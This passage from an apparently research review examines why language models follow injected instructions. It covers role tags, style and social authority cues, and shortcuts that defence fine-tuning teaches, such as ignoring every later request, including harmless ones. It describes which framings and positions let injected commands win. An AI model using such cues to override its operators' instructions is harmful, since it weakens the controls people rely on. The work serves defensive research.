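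Training examples in which a passage's tag conflicts with its style could well be too uniform. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways of resisting an injection. A model may identify the passage as tool output, in which case the wording of the command shouldn't matter, or it may recognise the command as a familiar kind of attack, in which case a new wording may get through. Both produce the right answer on familiar examples, so a developer could add thousands of these conflicts and still teach the model only what attacks tend to look like.

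The last step has the most direct evidence. In the four open models that Ye and colleagues examined, text in the style of a user still registered internally as mostly user text when it carried a tool tag. This shows that style can outweigh a tag, but not that it does so because the model learned the style first. They also found that text in the style of a model's reasoning registered as reasoning even inside user tags, and a reasoning model probably acquires much of that style in post-training. If so, the model learned the style and the tag at about the same time, and the close correlation between them would explain the result better than the order in which the model learned them.

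### The inheritance conjecture

Ye has offered the timing explanation briefly, as a conjecture. Asked on LessWrong about training models to respect role boundaries, he wrote as charlescye, "I suspect the role behaviors are inherited heavily from pretraining". He added that if a model has already learned the correlates of each role by then, they would be difficult to override with later training. His paper's experiments don't test this, because they used finished models and did not vary when the models learned about roles.

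#### The persona selection model

Ye compares his suspicion to a broader account of what post-training does. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires some model of the people in it. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. They don't claim the idea is new, and several earlier writers had discussed it.

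Marks and colleagues draw part of their evidence from how models generalise. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, but this effect disappears if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code. Their explanation is that slipping flaws into someone's code suggests a malicious character, while supplying them on request suggests an obedient one. They also cite research that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in models' internal activations associated with being an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful human characters.

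Their argument about reuse is the most relevant to instruction hierarchies. They think deep learning is probably biased towards adapting existing mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates. A model that has to sort system, user and tool text might likewise adapt whatever it already used to tell speakers apart, which in pretraining was mostly wording and layout.

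This extends the persona selection model, which describes the Assistant's character and barely covers how to rank sources. Taken alone, the persona selection model might even predict resistance to injection. A conscientious human assistant summarising a web page wouldn't obey a stranger's request on it, so a good simulation of that person shouldn't either. Explaining why injections work requires the further assumption that the language model misidentifies the speaker. Imitation of a trusted speaker also doesn't explain every attack. Marks and colleagues discuss meaningless-looking strings, optimised by a program, that make models comply with harmful requests. They attribute this effect to flaws in the underlying model that corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant.

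They observed that when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook file instead of writing a poem. The formatting evidently has a large effect on whether the model answers at all, even though the model learned what the formatting means mainly in post-training. A tag can therefore strongly affect whether a model answers without determining whose instructions it follows.

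Post-training can also create preferences that affect text outside the Assistant's own turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a person flips a coin to decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and had it continue the person's side of the conversation. In one version, it chose the result leading to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. The base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. This difference is hard to reconcile with a general rule that late training has only narrow effects.

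Marks and colleagues are unsure how far post-training merely draws out what a model already contains. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They expect the case that post-training adds nothing new to weaken as developers scale it up, although they hadn't noticed the persona selection model's predictions getting worse during 2025.

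#### Labels that never disagree with style

Labeling the source of every passage from the start of pretraining would avoid adding control late, but another participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that this wouldn't be enough. If unforgeable labels always agree with the style of the text, style predicts everything the label predicts, so the network's learning biases determine which cue it uses. The participant recommended introducing the labels in pretraining and then adding post-training examples in which label and style conflict.

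A toy calculation makes the point clearer. Suppose a model decides whether to treat a passage as the user's by computing

score = aT + bS,

where T is +1 for a user label and −1 for a tool label, S is +1 if the passage sounds like a user and −1 if it doesn't, and a positive score means "user". The weights a and b are what the model learns. If label and style always agree, the score is (a + b)T, and the data can't reveal how to divide the total between the two weights. Standard gradient training raises both by the same amount, so the gap between them stays as it was.

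Now suppose that pretraining without labels has left b at 4 and a at 0, and that post-training raises their sum to 5, with b at 4.5 and a at 0.5. An injection that sounds like a user but carries a tool label scores 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, so the model treats it as the user's. If the labels had been there from the start, both weights would have grown from 0 to 2.5, and the injection would score 0 because style and label would carry equal weight. Pushing the score below zero requires training examples where the two conflict. Enough of these would also work on the model that learned the labels late, but it would need more of them, so in this toy case lateness increases the amount of training needed without setting a permanent limit.

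Real networks are much more complicated, and one cue may be easier to learn than the other. The same participant also pointed out that the conflicting examples must train the model to refuse the injected command, not just identify its source.

### Rival explanations

Models may instead have had too little post-training on the hierarchy. If so, more examples of the same kind should keep reducing attack success, including for unfamiliar attacks, without any change to pretraining. OpenAI's IH-Challenge gives this explanation some support, since its gains in robustness came entirely after pretraining. But higher robustness scores may not mean a stronger instruction hierarchy. charlescye suspects that heavy adversarial training leads models to trust their own reasoning less and to give less weight to role privileges in general, though his evidence is anecdotal.

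Another possible explanation is the design of the training data. If so, replacing easy examples with varied conflicts between tag and style should help, even if the number of examples and their timing stay the same. Moving the old examples into pretraining should help little, for instance when their tags never disagree with their style. This explanation and the timing claim could both be true, because a model with long-established habits may need better data to change them.

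The remaining explanation is that the architecture has no built-in way to label text by its source. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) give the strongest form of this argument in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They define a property under which decisions such as refusing a request or calling a tool may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on irrelevant differences in its encoding. They argue that no training can guarantee this property while trusted and untrusted text pass through the same representations.

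Their proof begins with the difficulty of recovering a source from a representation. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible guess is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Pant and colleagues add that attention allows untrusted text to influence the model's decisions, and that a finite amount of training can't cover every way of encoding a message.

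The overlap is certain for raw token embeddings, since a word such as "help" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. But Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for later layers, which combine each word with its context, including the role tags. Their conclusion also concerns only perfect prevention, so a model that failed once in a million attempts would be consistent with it. And under their narrow reading of the property, which covers only differences in encoding, a plainly worded request like the one on the composting page falls outside it, because it changes what the page means.

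The theorem does not depend on when training happens, so it would apply equally to a model that had learned the ranking from its first token. If architecture were the whole explanation, teaching the ranking earlier would not help, while separating the sources would help no matter how late a developer did it. Pant and colleagues list designs that the theorem does not cover, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention masks that block untrusted text from trusted computation, and an external program that decides which tools the model may use.

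Missing information about sources explains some failures. When Panthi and colleagues put written markers around the pasted text, without retraining the models, the error rate fell significantly in 19 of the 20 models. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 19.0 to 2.0 per cent. OLMo-2-32B's fell from 66.7 to 35.3 per cent, and then to 0.3 per cent with an added instruction to leave out anything beyond the markers. Models that have learned to respond to markers can evidently use them well, at least when the other text is harmless and nobody is trying to mislead them.

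Zhang and colleagues also attribute indirect injection to the architecture, but their Provenance-Aware Transformer must be trained to learn what each source label means. The trained model relies heavily on those labels, which is evidence against the idea that a signal added after pretraining must have little influence. It is weaker evidence about ordinary role tags, which don't adjust attention directly or single out the injected words.

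## Role tags compared with social cues to authority

The argument for the timing claim assumes that pretraining teaches a model social cues to authority, and that these cues can outweigh role tags. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of cue on the same set of conflicting instructions and found that models gave more weight to phrases such as "CEO requires" than to the system tag. Geng, Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining is the reason.

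### Six pairs of contradictory rules

Geng and colleagues took 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added pairs of formatting rules that no single response can satisfy. They used six pairs: English or French, all capitals or all lowercase, at least 300 words or fewer than 50, at least ten sentences or fewer than five, including or avoiding certain keywords, and using the word "like" often or rarely. They combined every task with every pair twice, giving priority to a different rule each time, for a total of 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 test items.

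To test role tags, the researchers put the rule that should take priority in the system message, and the task and the opposing rule in the user message. A program then checked which rule the response satisfied. The test involved no attack, so it measured whether the system message takes priority in ordinary use.

The six models, all from 2024 and since superseded, were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Given one rule at a time, they followed it in 74.8 to 90.8 per cent of cases. When the rules conflicted, the average share of responses that followed only the system's rule ranged from 9.6 per cent for Qwen to 45.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Stating in the system message that the model must always follow the rule often helped, but the best result was only 63.8 per cent, from GPT-4o.

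### Two measures

Geng and colleagues sort the responses into three groups. R₁ is the share that obeys only the higher-priority rule, R₂ the share that obeys only the lower-priority rule, and R₃ the share that obeys neither. The priority adherence ratio leaves out the third group:

PAR = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂).

Suppose that, out of 100 responses, 20 obey only the system's rule, 60 obey only the user's and 20 obey neither. The ratio is 20 / (20 + 60), or 25 per cent. It would also be 25 per cent if 2 responses obeyed only the system's rule, 6 obeyed only the user's and 92 obeyed neither. The ratio therefore measures how often the model obeys the system's rule when it obeys exactly one of the two, but not how often it obeys neither.

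Models also prefer some rules to others, whoever gives them. To measure this, the researchers put both rules in the user message with no stated priority, tried both orders, and computed the constraint bias:

CB = (R_c1 − R_c2) / (R_c1 + R_c2),

where R_c1 and R_c2 are the shares of responses that obey the first and second rule. If 70 of 100 responses obey only the lowercase rule and 10 obey only the capitals rule, the bias is 60/80, or 0.75 towards lowercase. Zero means no preference.

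Many of the biases Geng and colleagues measured were larger than 0.5. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, ten or more sentences to fewer than five, and avoiding keywords to including them. Other preferences varied, with Qwen strongly favouring short answers and Llama-8B long ones. The researchers suspect that the shared preferences come from pretraining data, where most text is in lowercase, or from design features the models share. If pretraining is responsible, it can weaken the effect of role tags without teaching the model anything about authority.

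These preferences don't distort the priority adherence ratio much, because each rule has priority in half of the items. A model that always wrote in lowercase would score 50 per cent on the items about capital letters. A model that ignored priority would also score 50 per cent if the position of the rules made no difference.

### CEOs, journals and majorities

To compare role tags with social cues, Geng and colleagues tested three of the six models. They put both rules in a single user message and attributed one to a source of higher standing and the other to a source of lower standing. The pairs of sources were a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, and a majority and a minority of people such as experts. The researchers varied the order of the rules and which rule had the higher-standing source. The February 2025 version of *Control Illusion* does not include this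 experiment. The priority adherence ratios, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

All three models scored higher with every social framing than with the system tag. However, a model that ignored the social framings would score 50 per cent, and Qwen scored only four points above that with the CEO framing. The 40-point gap between its CEO and system-tag scores is mostly due to its low score with the tag. Claude scored below 50 per cent on two of the framings, following the intern more often than the CEO and the blog more often than *Nature*. Only the majority framing clearly worked on all three models.

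The experiment also never put a tag in conflict with a social cue, such as a system message that asks for English and a user who says that the CEO requires French. Comparing ratios from two separate tests can't show which cue the model would follow.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) retested the social framings and extended them to the Llama models. The Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B obeyed the rule from the source with higher standing in 31.2 to 60.8 per cent of responses, depending on the framing and the amount of detail in the prompt. With system tags, the range was 4.3 to 17.8 per cent. The figures for tags match those in *Control Illusion* to the decimal, so only the social figures add new evidence.

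These figures are R₁ values, so responses that obeyed neither rule lower the score. If a fifth of responses obeyed neither, a model that ignored social standing would score 40 per cent. Qwen's scores, between 31.2 and 47.0 per cent, may therefore show little deference to standing. Llama-70B's score of 60.8 per cent for the CEO in the more detailed prompts does show a clear preference.

### Does pretraining explain the gap?

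Geng and colleagues reason that social hierarchies appear throughout ordinary text, while system and user roles arrive mainly in post-training. They suggest that models learn the social hierarchies in pretraining as "latent behavioral priors" and call their results preliminary evidence for this. But they didn't test a base model, and in a post-trained model the effect of a social cue could come from either pretraining or post-training.

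*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on a related behaviour, in which a model changes its answer because of a cue in the prompt. It reports that the mechanism that makes a model adopt a stated opinion already exists in the base model, and that post-training strengthens it. The mechanism relies on attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The ten strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect in the post-trained model as in the base model.

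*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports a similar split between pretraining and post-training. Copying the base model's weights for the relevant heads into a post-trained model barely changed how often it gave up a correct answer, so post-training had not built the behaviour into those weights. Yet fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing the cues that trigger the behaviour, was enough to produce it in chat format. Fine-tuning on the same texts without chat roles did not strengthen the effect of the cue. If deference to a CEO develops in the same way, pretraining supplies the mechanism but post-training accounts for much of its strength. However, these experiments concern answers to questions, and models may handle conflicting instructions differently.

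Some evidence also suggests that social standing has little effect by itself. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), telling a model that its partner had a PhD and 18 years of experience made a difference of 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Explicit instructions about authority had more effect, which the paper attributes to training models to follow instructions. In *Control Illusion*, the CEO and the intern both "require" something, so only the job title distinguishes them. This may be why the framing hardly affected Qwen.

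#### Differences in layout

The tests of role tags and social cues also differ in layout. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Position, Role or Label?* that *Control Illusion* always puts the system message first but varies the order of the socially framed rules. The system and user rules are also in separate messages, while the socially framed rules share one.

Laddha and colleagues tested how the order and placement of conflicting instructions affect which one a model follows. They used 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, running the Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 26 configurations in all. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed one of them followed the first. That share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points when each instruction had its own message. The system's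 rule in *Control Illusion* comes first but in its own message, so coming first may help it little. Order may matter less for the older models, since Geng and colleagues found that it had minimal influence in their social tests.

Laddha and colleagues also compared a tag with a written label by sending the same instruction either in a real system message or in a user message with a line identifying it as the operator's policy. On formatting tasks, the kind that *Control Illusion* uses, the real tag showed no clear disadvantage in any of the 26 configurations. On tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, models followed the instruction less often with the real tag in every configuration, by 6 to 49 points. But the tool descriptions are also in the system or developer message, so the tag may not be the cause. A written label therefore has no general advantage over a tag, although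 "operator" may convey less social authority than "CEO".

#### Differences in training

GPT-4o mini did best on tags, and OpenAI had published a method for training models on a hierarchy. Geng and colleagues credit that training for how rarely GPT-4o obeyed only the user's rule after remarking on a conflict. It remarked on a conflict in 12.0 per cent of responses, and obeyed only the user's rule in 0.7 per cent of those. Llama-70B remarked on conflicts more often, but obeyed only the user's rule in 37.7 per cent of those responses.

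Laddha and colleagues found a similar difference between newer models. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to rank system over developer over user messages. When the operator's instruction came first, the smaller gpt-oss model followed it in 62.9 per cent of the replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions, and the larger model did so in 75.7 per cent. The equivalent figures were 6 to 17 per cent for Qwen 3 and 12 to 42 per cent for Qwen 3.5. The families also use different chat formats, so training may not explain the whole difference, but the pattern fits the rival explanation that weak hierarchies result from too little training of the right kind.

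Results were less encouraging in a small trial in the 2025 version of *Control Illusion*, where Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-8B on four types of conflict and found inconsistent gains on the other two. They describe the setting as naive. OpenAI's much larger IH-Challenge project later achieved broader improvements through post-training alone.

### Inside Llama-3.1-8B

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, looked for differences in how Llama-3.1-8B internally processes the two kinds of conflict. It expanded the *Control Illusion* tests to 120,000 prompts and estimated how much the words of each rule raised or lowered the model's score for the first token of its response.

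The system's rule contributed at least as much as the user's in 6.52 per cent of cases, while the majority's rule contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.01 per cent. The two rules pushed the score in opposite directions in 25.61 per cent of system-user conflicts and 16.42 per cent of majority-minority conflicts. In these opposed cases, the system's rule supported the chosen token 10.92 per cent of the time, and the majority's rule did so 71.74 per cent of the time. Zeng concludes that the model detects conflicts between system and user but has no consistent way of resolving them in the system's favour.

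This is weak evidence that the model "detects" anything. The first token may carry little information about whether a response will have five sentences or ten, and the workshop abstract of *Who is In Charge?* reports a 17 per cent rate of opposition between system and user. The measure also divides each contribution by the sum of the two, which reverses their order when that sum is negative.

Zeng also trained linear probes to predict which rule the model would follow. The probe directions for the three social framings resembled one another, but those for system-user conflicts were nearly unrelated to them. This counts against the idea that a model handles role tags by reusing what it learned about social authority. But Llama-3.1-8B barely obeys the system tag, and a model that obeyed it reliably might show more overlap. In a test on a single question, Zeng added the difference between the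 two kinds of activation to system-user prompts, and the answers became shorter whether the system or the user had asked for brevity.

Zeng and colleagues later found a method, V-Steer, that did strengthen the system's rule. Attention heads combine information from earlier tokens by taking a weighted sum of vectors called values. V-Steer finds the heads in which the user's rule contributes more than the system's to the first token. In those heads, it multiplies the values for the system's rule by 3.5 and those for the user's rule by 0.25.

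Without any training, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's obedience to the system's rule from 6.8 to 83.5 per cent. Reversing the method cut its obedience to the CEO from 42.1 to 14.9 per cent. The model had evidently processed the system's rule well enough to follow it, and its response to the CEO was easy to change. However, the researchers specified which rule should win, so the result is not evidence that the model had learned the ranking.

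A version of V-Steer that scales whole messages reduced Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6 per cent. At a gentler setting, Llama scored 64.2 per cent and followed the system's rule 60.6 per cent of the time.

### Models of 2026

More recent models do much better on system-user conflicts. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which upheld the system's requirement 84.6 per cent of the time on average. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1 and Qwen 3 235B 60.4. On formatting rules, the nearest match to *Control Illusion*, the same three models scored 97.9, 91.7 and 62.0 per cent. A model can sometimes pass by refusing the user's request, so these scores are not priority adherence ratios.

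How the system's rule is worded still matters for some models. On a shared set of tests, Qwen 3 scored 33.1 per cent with plainly worded rules and 70.6 per cent when the system message also included an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. GPT-5.4 scored 98.4 per cent even with the plain wording. A model can do well against users but worse against tool text, which matters more for indirect prompt injection. Grok 4.20 upheld 92.7 per cent of system requirements against users, but resisted only 61.2 per cent of conflicting instructions in tool outputs.

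*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 pairs of conflicting rules on eight models, both in separate system and user messages and together in one user message, to isolate the effect of the system tag. The tag raised the first rule's success rate by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and by 20 in gpt-oss-20b. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which Geng and colleagues had also tested, the tag lowered it by 29 and 15 points respectively.

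The control removes both the role tag and the boundary between messages. If these models favour the first instruction in a message as strongly as the models Laddha and colleagues tested, the comparison understates the tag's contribution. The negative results for the older models may then be due to the separate messages. The gain in Gemma-4-31B is harder to attribute to the message format, and suggests that a model can learn to give a role tag substantial weight.

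None of these studies repeats the comparison with CEOs, journals and majorities. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested a related cue on eight models, including GPT-5.4. They asked trivia questions with a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned 45 to 88 per cent of otherwise correct answers. The five open models changed their answers least often when the note was a hedged suggestion and most often when it cited a verified source.

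GPT-5.4 follows nearly all system rules when users try to override them, but abandons many correct answers when a note claims authority. These results are compatible because an instruction hierarchy ranks commands, and the note only makes a factual claim. An agent summarising the composting page has to take the advice from the page, so it could accept a false statement there even if it ranked instructions perfectly.

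## Shortcuts learned in fine-tuning

A model can pass tests of an instruction hierarchy without learning anything about roles. Suppose every training example has a task such as translation in the system message, followed by a user message containing a stray request. The trusted instruction carries the system tag, comes first and describes a familiar kind of task. A model that relied on any one of these cues would give the right answers in training and in any test built the same way. Which cue it relied on would matter only when an input broke this pattern, as when a developer opens the system message with background information or a user's text contains a request for a translation.

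Testing on examples held back at random from the training collection can't expose this problem. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a small classifier to detect malicious prompts, and it scored 100 per cent on a random held-back sample. About 70 per cent of the prompts in that sample shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. On a test consisting mostly of attack types missing from training, the classifier's accuracy was 75.5 per cent. The classifier screens text separately from the language model and has no roles to learn, but a fine-tuned language model can get a misleading score in the same way.

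### The same sentence in two roles

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, looked for such shortcuts in language models. They first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's 2024 method. In their test, the system message set limits, such as a ban on specific investment advice, and the user asked for something outside them. They then added a sentence that lifted the limits, placing it in either the user message or the system message. A model that understood roles should give that sentence much more weight when it appears in the system message.

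The fine-tuned model refused 99.8 per cent of the time when the sentence lifting the limits was in the user message and 99.2 per cent when it was in the system message. The original model refused 100 and 74 per cent of the time, respectively. A system message that sets limits and then lifts them contradicts itself, so refusing in that case isn't clearly wrong. But fine-tuning almost eliminated the model's response to the sentence's role.

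Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples to study roles separately from the recognition of attacks. In these examples, system text was always an instruction and user text was always data, though each user message could be read as either. For instance, one system message asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message was "What if humans could live forever?" The right response was "Hypothetical". The researchers tested the model as a password checker, using attacks collected from two online games, Gandalf and TensorTrust. Because the model had seen no attacks in training, it couldn't pass by recognising them.

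### Task type as a cue

Training helped a great deal against the Gandalf attacks but much less on TensorTrust, where the model resisted only a third of the attacks. The failures included a case where the model obeyed a user's request to check grammar, although the system message had set a different task. Grammar checking resembled the tasks that appeared in system messages during training.

Researchers tested whether a fine-tuned model relied on the role tags by swapping the contents of the system and user messages in examples kept out of training. If it had relied on the tags, its answers would have changed, because the text it was supposed to follow was now different. Its answers stayed largely the same, so it was evidently using the type of task to determine which text to follow.

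The researchers then added swapped examples to the training data, with target responses that ignored the user's text. Resistance to TensorTrust attacks that try to extract the system message rose from 33 to 96 per cent, and resistance to attacks that try to make the model grant access rose from 33 to 72 per cent.

### Text near the start

In both the training data and these tests, the system message contained only the task. Real system messages often open with general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant". When Wang and colleagues put remarks like this before the task, the retrained model became far more likely to follow the user's request. Putting the same remarks after the task did much less harm.

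To find out why, they used a simpler test that let them directly compare the model's scores for possible first words. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No", and the attack was meant to make it begin with a different word. With nothing inserted, the model resisted every attack. Its success rate fell below 50 per cent with the first inserted remarks and kept falling gradually as more were added.

Inserted remarks add meaning as well as distance, so the researchers ran two more experiments to isolate distance. In one, they inserted tokens with no content, such as line breaks. In the other, they left the text unchanged but raised the task tokens' position numbers, which tell the model where each token is in the sequence, so that the task appeared further from the start. In both, the model gradually stopped treating the task as an instruction as the distance grew. The altered numbering was unfamiliar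 to the model and may have disrupted it in other ways, but the empty tokens had the same effect without renumbering.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model treated only the text nearest the start as a privileged system instruction, and gave the rest of the system message about the same priority as the user's request. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that the internal signal for system text weakens with distance from the start. If a developer opens the system message with a harmless sentence, the real instructions after it could lose their priority.

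### A gap in the position numbers

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, position-enhanced fine-tuning, leaves a gap in the numbering between the system and user messages. If the last system token has position number *k*, the first user token gets

k + 1 + d,

where *d* is the size of the gap. With *k* at 8 and *d* at 512, the user's text starts at 521 instead of 9. The order within each message stays the same, and every user token has a number that reflects the gap. The method therefore resembles the source labels in ISE, but it reuses a signal that the model already processes.

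The table shows the percentage of attacks that Llama resisted. The third and fourth columns use the initial training data, with either retrained embeddings for the tokens around the role names or a gap of 512. The last column uses the swapped examples and no gap.

| Attack set | Before training | Initial data | Retrained role markers | Position gap | Swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 93 | 85 | 94 |
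| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 89 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 4 | 33 | 35 | 62 | 96 |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 4 | 33 | 32 | 37 | 72 |

Retraining the role markers changed little. The gap helped more, especially against extraction. In a second model, Gemma-2-9b, it raised resistance to extraction from 70 to 92 per cent and to hijacking from 37 to 50 per cent. It had little effect on ordinary use, with Llama's accuracy on harmless password checks falling from 98 to 96 per cent. The gap also reduced the position shortcut. After training with swapped examples, both models handled remarks placed before the task better with a gap than without one, and even better than models trained on examples that contained such remarks. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) points out that the tests of this method did not include injections with forged role markers.

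The swapped examples worked much better against the task-type shortcut than the gap did. They increased the amount of training data as well as its variety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Wang and colleagues object that repairing data in this way never ends, because each new dataset may contain another shortcut. This happened in their own experiments, where the model trained on swapped examples relied on position. But even with the gap, Llama failed to resist 63 per cent of the hijacking attacks.

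### Injections that always come last

In SecAlign's training examples, the injected instruction always came at the end of the data, so a model could learn to ignore the last instruction it saw without checking where it came from. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) changed this placement when they adapted the method to larger models in *Meta SecAlign*.

Meta SecAlign added a role called "input" to Llama's chat format for untrusted data, and built about 19,000 training pairs from a public instruction dataset. It placed the injected instruction before the data half the time and after it the other half. It also replaced the dataset's answers, which an older OpenAI model had written, with answers from the undefended Llama model. It used the same loss as SecAlign.

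They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with and without each change to see what it contributed. The table's first results column gives the percentage of harmless AgentDojo tasks the model completed. The next two give attack success rates on AgentDojo and on SEP, a set of general instructions with injections in the data.

| Training data | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks | SEP attacks |
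|---|---|---|---|
| No defence training | 56.7 | 14.1 | 88.4 |
| Dataset's answers, injection last | 6.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Dataset's answers, position varied | 15.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Llama's answers, injection last | 15.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Llama's answers, position varied | 77.3 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

The versions trained with the injection always last had the lowest attack success rates, but they completed at most 15.5 per cent of the harmless tasks. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Chen and colleagues report that a model trained this way learned to ignore the user's request as well as the injection, and returned empty output. The AgentDojo tests may have made this worse because they repeated the user's request after the tool output as a reminder, which made it the last instruction in the input.

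Some models therefore learn to ignore instructions that come late in the context, but for the wrong reason. Such a model might ignore a newsletter request at the bottom of the composting page but obey the same request at the top. It might also ignore a user who pastes the page first and then asks for a summary.

Varying the position raised task completion by only nine points when the researchers kept the dataset's original answers. Most of the improvement appeared when they also replaced those answers. They suggest that the original answers, which came from an older model, taught Llama an unfamiliar and worse style of response. *AgentDyn* (2026), a separate benchmark, also found that the released 70-billion-parameter model was more useful than the Llama model it came from, although attack success fell only slightly.

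Chen and colleagues also found that more training examples can make a defence worse. They trained a model on 50,000 examples from a different dataset, placing the injection last and using the dataset's own answers. SEP attacks then succeeded 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.1 per cent for the smaller dataset under the same conditions. They suspect that the larger dataset's longer documents made the injected instructions less prominent and too easy to ignore, which would mean that the model learned little from these examples.

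### Harmless questions in second place

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama 3 and Mistral on inputs without attacks. They put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for both answers. The table gives the percentage of questions left unanswered, by position, for MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (science).

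| Model | MMLU, first | MMLU, second | GPQA, first | GPQA, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 | 14.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 | 14.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 | 6.0 | 74.0 |

The researchers call these refusals, but they included every reply from which they couldn't extract an answer, even if it was just incomplete. For Llama, they also put the second question in the "input" role, which Meta-SecAlign reserves for untrusted data. A defended model may have skipped that question because of its role, even though the system message asked for both answers. The Mistral results are better evidence because both questions were in the same instruction.

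The undefended models' scores in this comparison came from questions asked one at a time, so they can't show whether those models also struggle with pairs of questions. Li and colleagues tested Mistral on multiple questions by putting five in each prompt. The undefended model's response rate stayed steady throughout, while the StruQ version's dropped sharply from the second question onwards. In StruQ's training data, the correct response to a second request was always to ignore it. The model seems to have learned to answer the first request and ignore any that followed, including those from the same trusted source.

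#### Trigger words and unfamiliar topics

Li and colleagues report two other shortcuts, for which the evidence is weaker. One is a reaction to words that are common in attacks. They asked models whether harmless prompts were injections, using a set of ordinary prompts and a set of 113 that contained such words. On the second set, the false alarm rate rose from 0.7 to 12.4 per cent for Llama with StruQ and from 0 to 15.9 per cent for Llama with SecAlign, but it also rose from 2.2 to 7.1 per cent for undefended Llama. It stayed near zero for Mistral with SecAlign. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 50 percentage points, comes from separate detection programs that screen prompts before a model reads them, so it is little evidence of how fine-tuning changed the models themselves.

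The other reported shortcut shows up as poor performance on topics missing from the defence data. Average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6 to 12.8 per cent for Llama with StruQ and from 23.3 to 10.1 per cent for Mistral with SecAlign. But the researchers didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Three of the four averages for defended models are also within a tenth of a point of the averages from the two-question test. Much of the apparent problem with topics may therefore be an effect of position.

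#### Failures on the first step

Defence training can also impair agents before position or suspicious words could affect them. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave agents 97 harmless tasks and checked whether the first action was valid. Agents choose this action after reading only their instructions and the user's request. Undefended Llama 3 produced a valid action in 96.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 22.7 per cent after StruQ and 52.6 per cent after SecAlign. StruQ's failures were mostly malformed commands, and SecAlign's were all refusals.

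Li and Zhao attribute these failures to shortcut learning. That is plausible for the refusals, but the model may have produced malformed commands simply because it could no longer reliably follow the format for using tools. Meta-SecAlign produced valid first actions in 94.8 per cent of tasks, although it started from a slightly newer Llama model. Evidently, defence training after pretraining doesn't have to damage basic tool use.

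### Poor data or late training

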